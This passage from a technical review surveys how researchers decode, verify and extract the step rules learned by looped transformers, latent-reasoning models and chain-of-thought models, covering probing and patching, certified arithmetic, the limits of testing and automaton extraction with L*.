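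They then averaged the difference between ready and used vectors over positions 5 to 11 and added this average to the used vector at position 14. This made the model apply the relation again. Adding a random vector of the same size did not.

The state in the travelling-state model changes in the same kind of way. The researchers copied the vector for the second entity of a walk to a later position, either just after the model had computed it (fresh) or five loops later (aged). The logit lens still recovered the correct entity from the aged vector 96.9% of the time, but the model could hardly use that vector for the next step. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged vectors made the aged vector usable again.

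| Design | What the researchers changed | Measure | Ready or fresh | Used or aged | Used or aged, plus the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | vector of relation 14 | correct next entity | 93.8% | 9.4% | 93.8% |
| Travelling state | vector of an entity | highest average probability of the correct next entity | 0.650 | 0.038 | 0.698 |

As a simplified example, suppose a vector contains two numbers, the state and a readiness value, as in (3, 1). The output layer uses only the first number, while the next step works only if the second is close to 1. If further loops turn the vector into (3, 0), the logit lens still gives 3, but the computation stops. Liang and colleagues point out that in real models, fresh and aged vectors also differ in size and shape, so they have not isolated a switch like the readiness value.

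The position that receives the state must also be prepared by earlier loops. Resetting it to its form before the first loop reduced the score from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the relation was perfectly readable there. An experiment by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues that froze positions early also suggests this.

A correct sequence of decoded states therefore shows that the values are present, but the next step may depend on properties that the decoder doesn't measure.

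### How both designs break down

The fixed-position model was right on every input with 11 relations, on 70.3% of inputs with 19 and on 1.6% of inputs with 29. On long inputs, it failed even at steps it usually got right on shorter ones. Liang and colleagues showed this by pairing inputs of 19 relations with inputs that had the same 19 followed by ten more. At steps 12 to 19, the model had the correct state 84.0% of the time on the short inputs and 5.5% of the time on the long ones.

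Only the end marker can attend to the ten extra relations, because they come after the others. When the researchers copied the end marker's vector from the short run into the long one just before a step, accuracy on that step rose to 83.6%, and attention to the required relation rose from 0.06 to 0.43. The damage was therefore in the end marker's vector, which holds the state, and not in the relations. This resembles the diluted attention in Huang, Wen and colleagues' analysis of written steps, although the cause is less certain here. The mark that separates ready relations from used ones also fades further along, with its size falling from 28.0 at relation 11 to 9.1 at relation 23.

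The travelling-state model's accuracy fell from 96.9% on 11 relations to 40.6% on 19 and 3.1% on 29, even with the best number of loops for each length. Extra loops lowered it further, to 23.4% on 19 relations with 30 loops. The model's states also became less distinct, with the average peak probability of the correct entity falling from 0.982 at step 5 to 0.713 at step 16.

Neither design has a good way to correct its errors. The first overwrites its only copy of the state, and the second keeps old states in a form it can no longer use. On a separate set of 64 inputs with 29 relations, the fixed-position model made an error on every input. It later showed a correct state again in 22 cases, but never stayed correct to the end. This behaviour fits the formula for errors that build up without recovery, except that the error rate rises with length instead of staying constant.

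### When the task merges states

Permutations keep all states apart, so a model that loses the current entity can't get the right answer except by luck. Other tasks are more forgiving. In the multiplication task modulo 50 described earlier, an input of 10 gives the rule s ← 10s + 1, and states 3 and 8 lead to the same result:

```
state s           3     8    13    18   ...    48
10s + 1          31    81   131   181   ...   481
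modulo 50        31    31    31    31   ...    31
```

Ten states lead to 31, and the other forty lead to 1, 11, 21 or 41. Before this step, the model needs only the remainder of s after division by 5. It doesn't have to distinguish 3 from 8, so a researcher who looks for the exact state may not find it, even though the model will answer correctly.

Liang and Pan (2026) worked out the general case in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* With modulus m, an input x merges the states in groups of size gcd(x, m), the greatest common divisor of x and m. Every nonzero input therefore keeps all states distinct when the modulus is a prime such as 41, but only 20 of the inputs from 1 to 49 do so when m = 50.

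Merging adds up over several steps. After k steps, the result is

s × (x₁ × x₂ × ... × x_k) + terms without s

If the product in brackets is a multiple of 50, the old state s drops out. With inputs drawn evenly from 1 to 49, this happens for about 60% of stretches of 10 inputs and about 91% of stretches of 20. A model that used only the last 20 inputs would get at least 91% of answers right on strings of any length.

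The results of Liang and colleagues fit this analysis fairly well. The fixed-position design extrapolated for all five composite moduli they tried and for the prime 11, but not for the primes 19 or 29. The travelling-state design extrapolated for four of the five composite moduli and none of the primes. The fixed-position model's states were readable almost throughout with modulus 11, but became clear only near the end with modulus 50. The travelling-state model also solved some randomly generated automata even though many of the true states stayed hard to read.

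Liang and colleagues therefore warn that correct extrapolation does not show that a model goes through the intended states. Failing to find a state with the logit lens also doesn't show that it is absent, because the model may represent it in another form, such as spread over several positions. For tasks that merge states, a fairer test would check for the distinctions that still affect the answer, such as the remainder after division by 5.

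Parity and the permutation tasks never merge states, but the carry in addition merges them at every column whose digits don't sum to 9. Merging doesn't guarantee success. The travelling-state design failed on modulus 50 and on the random automata whenever there were 16 different functions instead of 8, whether or not those functions merged states.

### How far one loop advances

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied looped models on another task without merging. The prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model has to follow them for up to 15 hops from a given node. Their main model, which applies a block of four layers eight times, learned the task in all five runs. A network with 32 separate layers never learned it with the same training. At a lower learning rate, the 32-layer network succeeded in four of five runs, so it can represent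 a solution but is harder to train.

In the looped model, probes found the nodes of the walk one after another across the loops. In the 32-layer network, on a four-hop walk, they typically found only the starting node for about the first 25 layers, then all the others within the next few.

The number of hops that the looped models advanced per loop depended on how many loops they had in training. With 16 loops for an eight-hop walk, they advanced about one hop per loop and then stopped. With four loops, they advanced several hops per loop. In the run that the researchers checked, the model did not take shortcuts around the ring. It passed through all twelve nodes on a twelve-hop walk, although four hops back would have led to the same place.

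The exception was a run in which the model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although the nodes at hops 2 to 7 never became readable to a linear probe. Merging can't explain this, because the ring keeps all states distinct. Either the model represented those nodes in a form the probe can't read, or it found the answer another way.

Patching gave mixed results. When Sesodia and colleagues copied the state from a prompt with the same ring but a different starting node, the model soon gave the other prompt's answer in nearly all cases. But the copied vectors might already have contained that answer. A stricter test uses two different rings, so the model must continue from the copied node along the links in its own prompt. Only one of five runs did this more often than chance, and it did so at most 19% of the time. The evidence for a step rule is much weaker here than in Liang and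 colleagues' fixed-position model, which scored 95.2% on a test of this kind.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) gives a formula for the pace. On permutation tasks, looped models solve a fixed number of positions per loop,

v ≈ (training length) / (number of loops in training)

so a model with one loop per symbol advances by one symbol per loop. In other words, training settles on the slowest pace that still finishes in time. The study confirmed this by patching, since the damage from a changed position spread through the sequence at the same speed. Models with ordinary separate layers learned to combine updates in parallel on these tasks instead.

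In the same experiments, looped models generalized fully on A5, where Zhang and colleagues' looped baseline had trouble. The baseline's trouble therefore probably came more from its training than from looping itself. S5 was harder, apparently because its multiplication table has 14,400 entries, and the models learned it only with a curriculum that taught the table first.

The pace can even vary within one model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped models to take eight hops around a ring, using only the final answer as a target. One model moved about one node per loop on some rings and two on others. They then froze a similar model and trained a small linear layer to adjust the vectors before one more loop. With one version of this layer, the loop advanced one hop in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two hops in 98.2%. The shared block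 can therefore carry out more than one update, and the incoming vectors determine which.

Attention seems to largely determine whether the model advances one hop or two. Copying the attention pattern of a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Models trained with a target for every loop could advance one hop in 100% of cases but two hops in only 13.2%, while models trained on final answers managed 66.5% and 50.5%. Targets for every loop therefore make a looped model more likely to contain a single step rule.

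Wu and colleagues also found a timing problem in looped parity models. In one model, the right answer appeared earlier than the scheduled loop, and the gap grew by about one loop for every 100 bits of input. A linear adjustment between loops removed most of this drift and raised accuracy on 101 to 500 bits from 45% to 74%. But the adjusted model did worse than the original on 505 to 1,000 bits, and the adjustment hardly helped one of the other two models.

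### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

In latent reasoning, a language model feeds vectors back to itself instead of writing a chain of thought in text. This raises the same questions as looped transformers do. Liang and Pan studied CODI, a method which trains a model to produce a few such vectors by imitating a version of itself that writes out the steps. They used the same multiplication task modulo 50.

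With two updates, CODI computed the intermediate state and kept it readable in all six of its thought vectors. In runs with a changed second input, restoring the first thought vector by patching brought back the correct answer about 80% of the time, while restoring one of the last never did. The final input went directly to the answer position without entering the thoughts, and the model combined it there with the intermediate state.

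With four or more updates, only the last one or two states were still readable in the thoughts. This was true even with 31 updates, and giving the model up to 20 thought vectors did not change it. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last state became unreadable. Liang and Pan explain both results by merging. With modulus 50, a rough summary of the early inputs is usually enough, but a prime modulus requires the model to keep track of everything, which CODI did not learn to do.

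Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested CODI and a similar method, Coconut, on more ordinary problems, using models with up to about a billion parameters. On two datasets of logic puzzles, removing every thought vector almost never changed the answers. When models were trained to answer both with and without latent thoughts, their scores in the two modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage that earlier work reported for latent reasoning on these puzzles probably came from training on worked solutions, not from extra computation at test time.

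On math word problems, the thoughts did matter. In one problem, the model has to work out how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The three steps of the solution give 30, 40 and 70, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found all three numbers when they applied the output layer to the thoughts. Depending on the model, they found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those answered incorrectly. They found solutions from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even when they took the best of five.

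In these figures, numbers that appear in the question count as part of the solution found. Three of the four models stored the results of steps but rarely the numbers used in those steps. When numbers from the question were not counted, the figures for these three models fell to between 8% and 17%.

The second method doesn't require a known solution. It starts with a guess about which calculation a thought vector might represent, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector changes to match. For instance, if the problem had 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 40. For the most readable model, this method found a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass only one of three checks, and in 67% when each had to pass all three. Such chains were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers, so a missing chain can help flag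 an answer that may be wrong.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the decoded steps. Their checks show that a vector changes with the numbers in the question, but they did not alter the vector itself to see whether the answer would change. Both methods also train models on correct written solutions, which may be why the thoughts resemble them so closely. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, without worked examples to imitate, could be much harder to decode.

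## Verifying a run, a step rule and a whole model

Probes and patching show how a model handles the inputs someone tested. Relying on the model for other inputs takes stronger evidence, and the amount of work depends on what one wants to establish.

### Three things to check

The smallest task is to check one written run. If a model writes odd, odd, even, odd for the bits 1 0 1 1, a short program can compare each state with the parity table. Four comparisons are enough to show that the answer is right, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it. The check also catches right answers with wrong steps, which made up about 4% of runs in the best case Nye and colleagues reported for Python traces. But checking one run doesn't show that the next will be correct.

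Checking the step rule is a larger task that involves giving the model every pair of state and symbol. Parity has 4 pairs, long addition has 200, and A5 has 3,600.

The largest task is to show that the whole model is right at every length. Testing can't do this, because there are 2^100 bit strings of length 100 alone, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

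| What one checks | Cases for parity | Cases for A5 | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 | this answer is right |
| The step rule | 4 | 3,600 | each single step is right, in the setting tested |
| All inputs of length 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^178 | the model is right at length 100 |

### From four table entries to every length

A model that iterates a rule offers a way to get from the step rule to the whole model. It works under four conditions:

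1. The model's next state depends only on the previous state and the next symbol.
2. Someone has checked the model's output for every such pair.
3. At every length, the model finds the right previous state and the right next symbol.
4. The process stops after the last symbol.

Write f for the model's step and δ for the correct table. Suppose the model's state after t symbols is correct. Then its next state is

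f(q_t, σ_{t+1}) = δ(q_t, σ_{t+1}) = q_{t+1}

so the state after t + 1 symbols is correct too. Since the starting state is correct, every later state is correct by induction, and the model stops with the right answer. The parity of a billion bits then rests on four checks.

A single pass has no repeated step to check. If the network combines updates in a tree, each level has its own weights and needs its own check. If it counts instead, the feed-forward part has to be correct for every possible total.

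The induction is hard to dispute, but people disagree about whether real models meet its conditions and what it takes to make them do so.

### When a step can use its whole history

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model can draw on everything it has written, so the next state may depend on more than the last state and symbol. By the 100th bit of a parity problem, there are 2^99 possible histories, and checking the step after each one is as infeasible as checking every string. This matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues' A5 model must have applied the table almost without error at its training length, yet it broke down on slightly longer inputs.

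In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) proves that no finite set of tests can rule out such a failure. The proof uses a trivial task with two states, u and v, and one symbol, a, that never changes the state. A model that starts in u should write u forever. The constructed model looks up the right state and gives it a score of R. It also has an attention head that adds a little to the score of v:

4Rk / (e^c + n)

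Here n is the number of tokens after the first one, k is how many of them are a, and e^c is the weight that the head gives to the first token. A large e^c keeps the addition small on short texts. Suppose the tests cover texts of up to 100 tokens. Mohsenvand's recipe then sets e^c to 305, with the following result:

| Step | Score added to v, as a multiple of R | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | u |
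| 46 (last step within the tests) | 0.48 | u |
| 100 | 0.80 | u |
| 151 | 0.998 | u |
| 152 | 1.002 | v |

This model passes every test by a wide margin but fails at step 152. If the tests covered longer texts, a larger e^c would move the failure to a later step.

The theorem limits what testing alone can establish but doesn't rule out a proof. Mohsenvand also shows that the guarantee holds again if earlier text can never shift any score by more than some amount τ, and the right token leads by more than 2τ for every pair. Someone would have to prove that bound for texts of every length by analyzing the weights.

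The mask in Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad hides the earlier states, which removes much of the problem. But in the parity version, the model still sees the whole question at every step. The question can take exponentially many forms, so a finite list of pairs doesn't cover all the inputs to a step.

### Networks that forget by design

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, met the conditions by making the programs recursive. Their LSTM controls a set of small programs. For addition, one program adds the current column and another moves the pointers one column to the left. In the ordinary version, the LSTM calls these programs in a loop and carries its internal state from column to column. In the recursive version, the addition program handles one column and then calls itself for the rest. Each call resets the internal state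 to zero, so what the network does can't depend on how many columns came before.

Each call now takes a fixed number of steps and sees only a few digits, so only finitely many situations can arise. Cai and colleagues listed these situations by running the correct program from every possible start, then checked whether the trained network matched the program in all of them. They describe this as the first proof that a learned neural program is correct on inputs of every size.

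After training on 200 sums of up to three digits, both versions correctly added every pair of numbers tested, with up to 5,000 digits. Only the recursive one came with a proof. On other tasks, the ordinary version failed early. For bubble sort, the training data contained lists of at most two numbers:

| Length of list | Ordinary | One recursive call | All three recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
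| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Sorting contains three loops that depend on the length of the list. With only one recursive call, the network still carried its internal state through the other two.

The proof depends on an accurate list of situations. If the list leaves one out, the program may reach it later and do something that was never checked. Including impossible situations is also a problem, because the correct program may not define what should happen in them. Cai and colleagues add that for inputs such as images or speech, the list could be too long to check, or infinite.

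Finding the right inputs at every length is a separate problem, and attention often fails at it on long texts. In the recursive programs, the network only chooses which way to move a pointer, and the environment fetches the digit. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) changes attention instead. Its networks run graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest paths from one node to all the others. Each node and edge has a state from a small fixed set. At each step, a node receives only one message, from the neighbour with the highest attention score, so a larger graph can't dilute it. Edge lengths can be any number, but the network uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states have equal priority.

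This leaves a finite number of combinations of states and messages. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked all of them by hand, along with the rule for ties, and concluded that the trained networks follow the correct algorithm on graphs of any size. The networks had trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and made no errors on any of the six algorithms on graphs of 1,600 nodes. At that size, a comparison network without these restrictions got 84.5% of the nodes right in the shortest-path task, but no graph entirely right.

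The training data had to contain the correct state at every step. The researchers tried training without these states only on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers outward from a starting node, and no network reached a perfect score even on the validation data. The best networks used their k states to number the first k layers and failed on later layers, much like a parity model that has memorized a list of counts.

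The networks also didn't have to learn when to stop, because Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran each one for as many steps as the correct algorithm takes. The looped models in *PAR* did learn when to stop, but only test results support their stopping rule.

### Certified arithmetic in a language model

Mohsenvand applied the same idea to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a pretrained model that can process images as well as text. A conventional program lays out a calculation on a grid, as a person would on squared paper, and shows the model a picture of three cells. In one pass, the model outputs the result for those cells and, in most procedures, which operation comes next. The program then writes the result into the grid and moves the view. The model receives only the current picture, so its output can't depend on earlier steps.

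For addition, the three cells are the carry and the two digits in a column. The carry is blank or 1, and each digit cell is blank or contains one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. These are the 200 entries of the addition table plus the cases with blank cells. One entry covers the case where nothing is left to add, and its correct output is a signal to halt. Multiplication, subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446 views. The original model got 12 of them right. With a small set of additional weights trained on the tables, it got all of them right.

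The proof, which Mohsenvand checked in Lean, shows that the model is right on inputs of every length if and only if it is right on every view the program can present. Testing all 2,446 views takes three and a half minutes on a laptop.

The theorem assumes that a view always produces the same output, but rounding differs between devices. The check therefore records how far the right token's score is ahead of the next best. The smallest lead was 3.02, so changing each score by less than 1.51 can't alter an output. Processing several views at once changed scores by up to 1.09 in the batches tested. Compressing an earlier version to 4-bit numbers changed scores far more, turning some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. A certificate for one device or number format may not hold for another. On a new device, the software by default rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest leads.

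The certificate also assumes that the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. With a lead of 3.02, a model that sampled tokens at the standard setting would be wrong on that view at least 4% of the time.

Mohsenvand compared the system with ten other models on 220 problems: sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The system solved all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207, and all three models' errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost as accurate as the system, but a user would have had no warning of its three wrong answers, which looked just like its right ones.

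The conventional program finds the next digits, moves the view and controls the outer loop of division, and the Lean proof assumes it does so correctly. The guarantee also applies only once the problem is on the grid. When a version of the model had to turn word problems into calculations itself, it got about 7% of them wrong. The certificate adds little to ordinary software, since a plain lookup table could do the network's part, but it does show that the weights of a pretrained language model can contain a fully checked step rule.

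### Why looping alone is not enough

These proofs depend on a small set of possible states. A looped transformer also repeats one step, but its state consists of vectors. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network whose state is D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with up to 2^(kD) states. With 16 numbers of 16 bits each, there are up to 2^256 states, too many to check the step on each one.

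Checking only the decoded states doesn't solve this. Liang and colleagues found that they could still read the correct entity from some vectors that the model could no longer use for the next step. A looped parity model could likewise pass all four checks with fresh vectors but fail later, when a vector that still decodes as "odd" has changed in some other way. A written "odd" is the same token every time, so written steps are easier to verify than loops, provided the model takes the state from the text and not from its own earlier vectors.

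### What no algorithm can decide

Jiang and colleagues proved that a softmax transformer can carry out any computation if its chain of thought has no length limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Any program can be translated into such a transformer, so an algorithm that could determine whether each of these transformers stops would also solve the halting problem. No such algorithm can exist. There is also no general algorithm for determining whether one of these models accepts any input at all, or whether two of them always agree.

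This doesn't contradict the proofs for particular models, because undecidability means only that no single method works for every model. The certified arithmetic model has a structure that makes a proof possible. Undecidability does limit what a correct step rule establishes. Mohsenvand, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) checked a pretrained language model on all 1,857 rules of a system that can run any program. With every rule correct, the model will execute any program faithfully, but no method can decide in general whether a given program ever finishes or does what its author wanted.

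### The cost of verifying a single pass

An algorithm can in principle answer such questions for a single pass with fixed precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string, and whether two transformers accept the same strings, when each attention head selects exactly one position. Both problems take polynomial time for finite automata with a fixed table, but they are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size N of the network. Under standard assumptions, the time can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^N).

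The shortest string that a small transformer accepts can be very long. Suppose the model accepts only strings that list the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a separator after each. At every separator, an attention head attends to the previous one, and a few comparisons determine whether the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted string contains 16 numbers, and adding a bit to each number doubles that count.

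Bergsträßer and colleagues extend this by stacking such lists into rows. Each row describes the tape of a Turing machine, and the transformer checks each row against the one before. The machine itself counts, so the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 4 that is 65,536 symbols, and for n = 6 about 1.8 × 10^19. The transformer rejects every shorter string, so testing only those would suggest that it rejects everything.

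Any finite automaton that accepts only such strings needs at least as many states as the shortest such string has symbols. Every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent automaton, but writing it out may be impossible in practice.

These are worst cases. The proof uses transformers that contain enormous counters, and a network trained on a simple task may not have one. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters, and say the evidence is mixed on whether training finds such compact solutions. For parity, there is no need to verify a single pass with fixed precision, because none is right at every length.

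Fixed precision is essential here. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that verifying a softmax transformer is undecidable, even for a single pass, when its precision is finite but has no upper limit.

### Proofs about transformer programs

One way around the cost is to verify a program that stands in for the network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed the first automatic method for C-RASP programs. It translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful verification tools. A C-RASP program counts over all earlier positions at once, but in Lustre the count becomes a running value:

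ones_t = ones_{t−1} + 1 if symbol t is a 1, otherwise ones_{t−1}

The method first rewrites even a program that describes a single pass as a rule that repeats at every position. A tool called Kind 2 then tries to prove that a property holds for inputs of every length, such as that two programs accept the same strings. If the property is false, the tool can return a string that is a counterexample.

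Jiang, Hague and colleagues used this to simplify programs. A search proposes a new program, Kind 2 compares it with the original, and any string on which they differ goes back into the search. For 15 of 18 languages, this produced a program proved equivalent to the original within five minutes. Verification took 10 to 91 seconds of that time. Questions about C-RASP programs are undecidable in general, so the tool can't succeed every time. The method doesn't cover parity, which has no C-RASP program in a single pass, and the researchers leave chains of thought to future work.

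A proof about a program applies to a trained transformer only if the two always agree, and this method never examines trained weights. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a network, extracts a discrete model from it and verifies that this model matches the target algorithm exactly. Its certificates cover the extracted model, and applying them to the network likewise requires further assumptions.

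### Correct steps that the answer doesn't depend on

A written trace is faithful if the model's answer depends on it, and a trace can be correct without being faithful. A correct trace is enough to check a single run, because if every step is right and the answer follows from the last one, the answer is right however the model found it. But faithfulness matters for predicting what the model will do next time. A model that writes correct parity states but gets its answer by counting the ones may fail when the count is unfamiliar, even though all its earlier traces appeared to follow the step rule.

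Researchers test faithfulness by changing the trace and observing the answer. On 1 0 1 1, where the correct states are odd, odd, even, odd, the usual changes look like this:

| Change | Example | Expected result if the answer depends on the written states |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake | the third state becomes odd | the next state and the answer become even |
| Cut the trace short | the model must answer after three states | it answers "even", or does worse |
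| Paraphrase | different words for odd and even | the answer stays the same |

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reviews studies of language models which found that such changes often leave the answer the same. When a mistake has no effect, the model may have worked out the answer outside the written steps, or it may have corrected the mistake, as Zhang and colleagues' model did after training on traces with errors. The mistake may also be harmless. In the multiplication task modulo 50, an input of 10 takes the states 3 and 8 to the same next state, so writing 8 instead of 3 just before that input changes nothing later, even if the model follows its written steps exactly. Parity and the permutation tasks are better for this test because a single wrong state always changes the result.

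Patel measured a different kind of unfaithfulness, in which the conclusion of a step doesn't follow from the evidence on the same line. The model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, fine-tuned to solve puzzles in which symbols replace the digits and operations of a set of equations. In an audit of 7,566 lines, its arithmetic was correct 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of line, but its verdicts on whether to keep or drop a candidate were correct only 16% to 57% of the time. On one line, the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded that nothing matched. It had apparently learned that a phrase like "none matches, drop" usually comes at the end of such a line.

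### A search that is easy to check and hard to learn

The same study tested whether a model can learn any procedure whose steps people can write down and check. Patel wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle, turned the programs' steps into chains of thought and fine-tuned the model on them. On four tasks that need only lookups and arithmetic, the model was right at least 99% of the time. On the symbol puzzles, the program solved 71%, but the model solved 1% to 7%. Patel also tried reinforcement learning, training on the model's own solutions and eleven versions of the chain of thought, but none of these raised the model's score.

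The symbol puzzles require a backtracking search, which assumes a value for a symbol, works out the consequences and goes back to try another value if they contradict an equation. The state of the search includes every assumption still open and every one already ruled out. When the training traces spelled out the search, the model often repeated attempts it had already made.

To test whether the search was the obstacle, Patel gave the model the digit behind each symbol. The model could then work from the question to the answer without searching, and its accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing only half of the digits hardly helped.

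The training loss fell almost to zero despite the problem, because each verdict in training followed a correct history. Results on an 8-bit string task suggest that it matters who writes the steps. Training on handwritten traces that stated the rule without a real search for it led to about 5% accuracy. Training on the model's own successful solutions raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

Patel's conclusion that a search of this kind has no faithful left-to-right chain of thought for a model to imitate is stronger than the experiments support. A transformer that writes enough steps can in principle carry out any search, but the limit here was 7,680 tokens. The other fine-tuned models had between 3 and 21 billion parameters, and the two largest models, with up to 671 billion, attempted only 20 puzzles each without fine-tuning. The winning entry in the competition that supplied the puzzles avoided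 the search. Its model memorized a catalog of 4,205 entries that list possible solutions for each type of puzzle, so its chain of thought only had to recall the candidates and check them.

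## Extracting the learned rule as a table, automaton or program

Extraction means trying to write down whatever rule a model follows, whereas verification checks whether the model follows a known rule. Extraction can be useful even when people already know the right rule, because the extracted rule may differ from it.

### Tabulating written steps and loops

The rule is easiest to extract when the model writes out its states. A researcher can then give the model every pair of state and symbol and record the next state it writes. Earlier text can also influence that state, so the researcher should repeat each query after histories of different lengths.

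The written steps also have to contain the automaton's states. Jiang and colleagues' parity program removes ones in pairs, so its steps contain no running parity to tabulate. The designers of the training format usually knew the step rule already, so a table extracted from a scratchpad model is more useful for checking whether the model learned that rule than for discovering it.

For a looped model, one decodes the state after each loop and records which state follows which, along with the symbol each loop used. Fan and colleagues' parity program, for example, starts with the last bit, so its states on 1 0 1 1 are odd, even, even, odd. Pairing these states with the bits from left to right would give contradictory entries, because a 1 in state "even" would lead to "odd" at the first bit and to "even" at the third. Another difficulty, in Liang and colleagues' models, is that two vectors can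 decode to the same state and still behave differently on the next loop.

### Learning an automaton from queries

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, does not need to know the states in advance. It finds them by comparing how a system responds when different beginnings of a string get the same endings. For a model that computes parity correctly, the answers look like this:

| Beginning | Answer with no ending | Answer with the ending 1 |
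|---|---|---|
| (empty) | even | odd |
| 0 | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |
| 1 0 | odd | even |
| 1 1 | even | odd |

The table has only two different rows, so the automaton has two states. Adding a 1 to a beginning switches the row and adding a 0 does not, which gives the four entries of the step rule. L* extends the table until it defines a complete automaton. L* then needs either a string for which this automaton and the model give different outputs, or confirmation that none exists. If it receives such a string, it adds it to the table and continues.

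With a neural network, the hard part is finding a counterexample, a string on which the network and the L* automaton disagree. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) divide the network's vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They search for short strings that reveal a conflict between the two automata, then run the network to see which one is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, they split a region. In principle, splitting regions would also separate vectors that decode to the same state but behave differently.

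The method recovered the correct automaton from recurrent networks trained on each of the seven Tomita grammars, small languages that researchers often use as tests. One of them contains the strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. Each extraction took under two seconds. In a larger test with 54 randomly generated automata, the method recovered 36 exactly.

The method can also expose errors that ordinary tests miss. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses had perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The last automaton that L* completed for this network had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues report that when a network has not generalized, the method typically finds several errors quickly,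 builds a large automaton and runs out of time.

Even when the two automata agree, this does not prove that either matches the network.

### The right automaton from the wrong model

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the method to single-layer transformers. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer doesn't compute each state vector from the previous one, so they ran it on the whole string each time and used the vector just before the output layer as the state. They trained the models on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols to output the automaton's state after every symbol, with three runs for each of seven languages. They extracted the correct automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, taking at most 0.3 seconds each time.

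Parity was one of the seven, and extraction produced the correct two-state automaton in two of three runs. Yet the parity models stayed correct for only about 17 symbols on average. At the end of 100-symbol strings, they were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The search for disagreements starts with the shortest strings and stops once its two automata agree, which can happen well before it reaches strings long enough for the model to make a mistake. Extracting the correct automaton is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the general rule. One also has to compare the automaton with the model on long strings, where it predicted the parity models' late answers only about half the time.

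The extracted automata were more informative for models trained only on strings in the language. For example, in the language of strings that contain only ones, a single 0 rules a string out for good, so a correct automaton needs a rejecting state that no symbol can leave. The models never saw a string with a 0 in training, and the automata extracted from them lacked this state. These automata matched every answer the models gave on the test strings, including the wrong answers at all of the last ten positions, and so showed what the models had learned instead of the intended rule.

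*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) also uses L*, but first builds a continuous-state automaton that simulates the transformer. Adriaensen and Maene object that this involves training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the extracted states belong to that network rather than to the transformer.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a method for extracting a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer that produces probabilities. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each transition, so it can represent probabilities. The method fills in a table of beginnings and endings like the one above, and the number of linearly independent rows gives the number of states. The table needs a row for every string up to a chosen length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 2.5 billion strings of at most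 two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real transformers because the table would be too large.

### Rewriting a single pass as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead work from the weights, translating a transformer into a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP whose operations closely match those of a GPT-2-style model. A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position number. It can compute attention scores from pairs of variables, use those scores to average a variable over earlier positions, transform each position separately, and turn variables into scores for the possible outputs.

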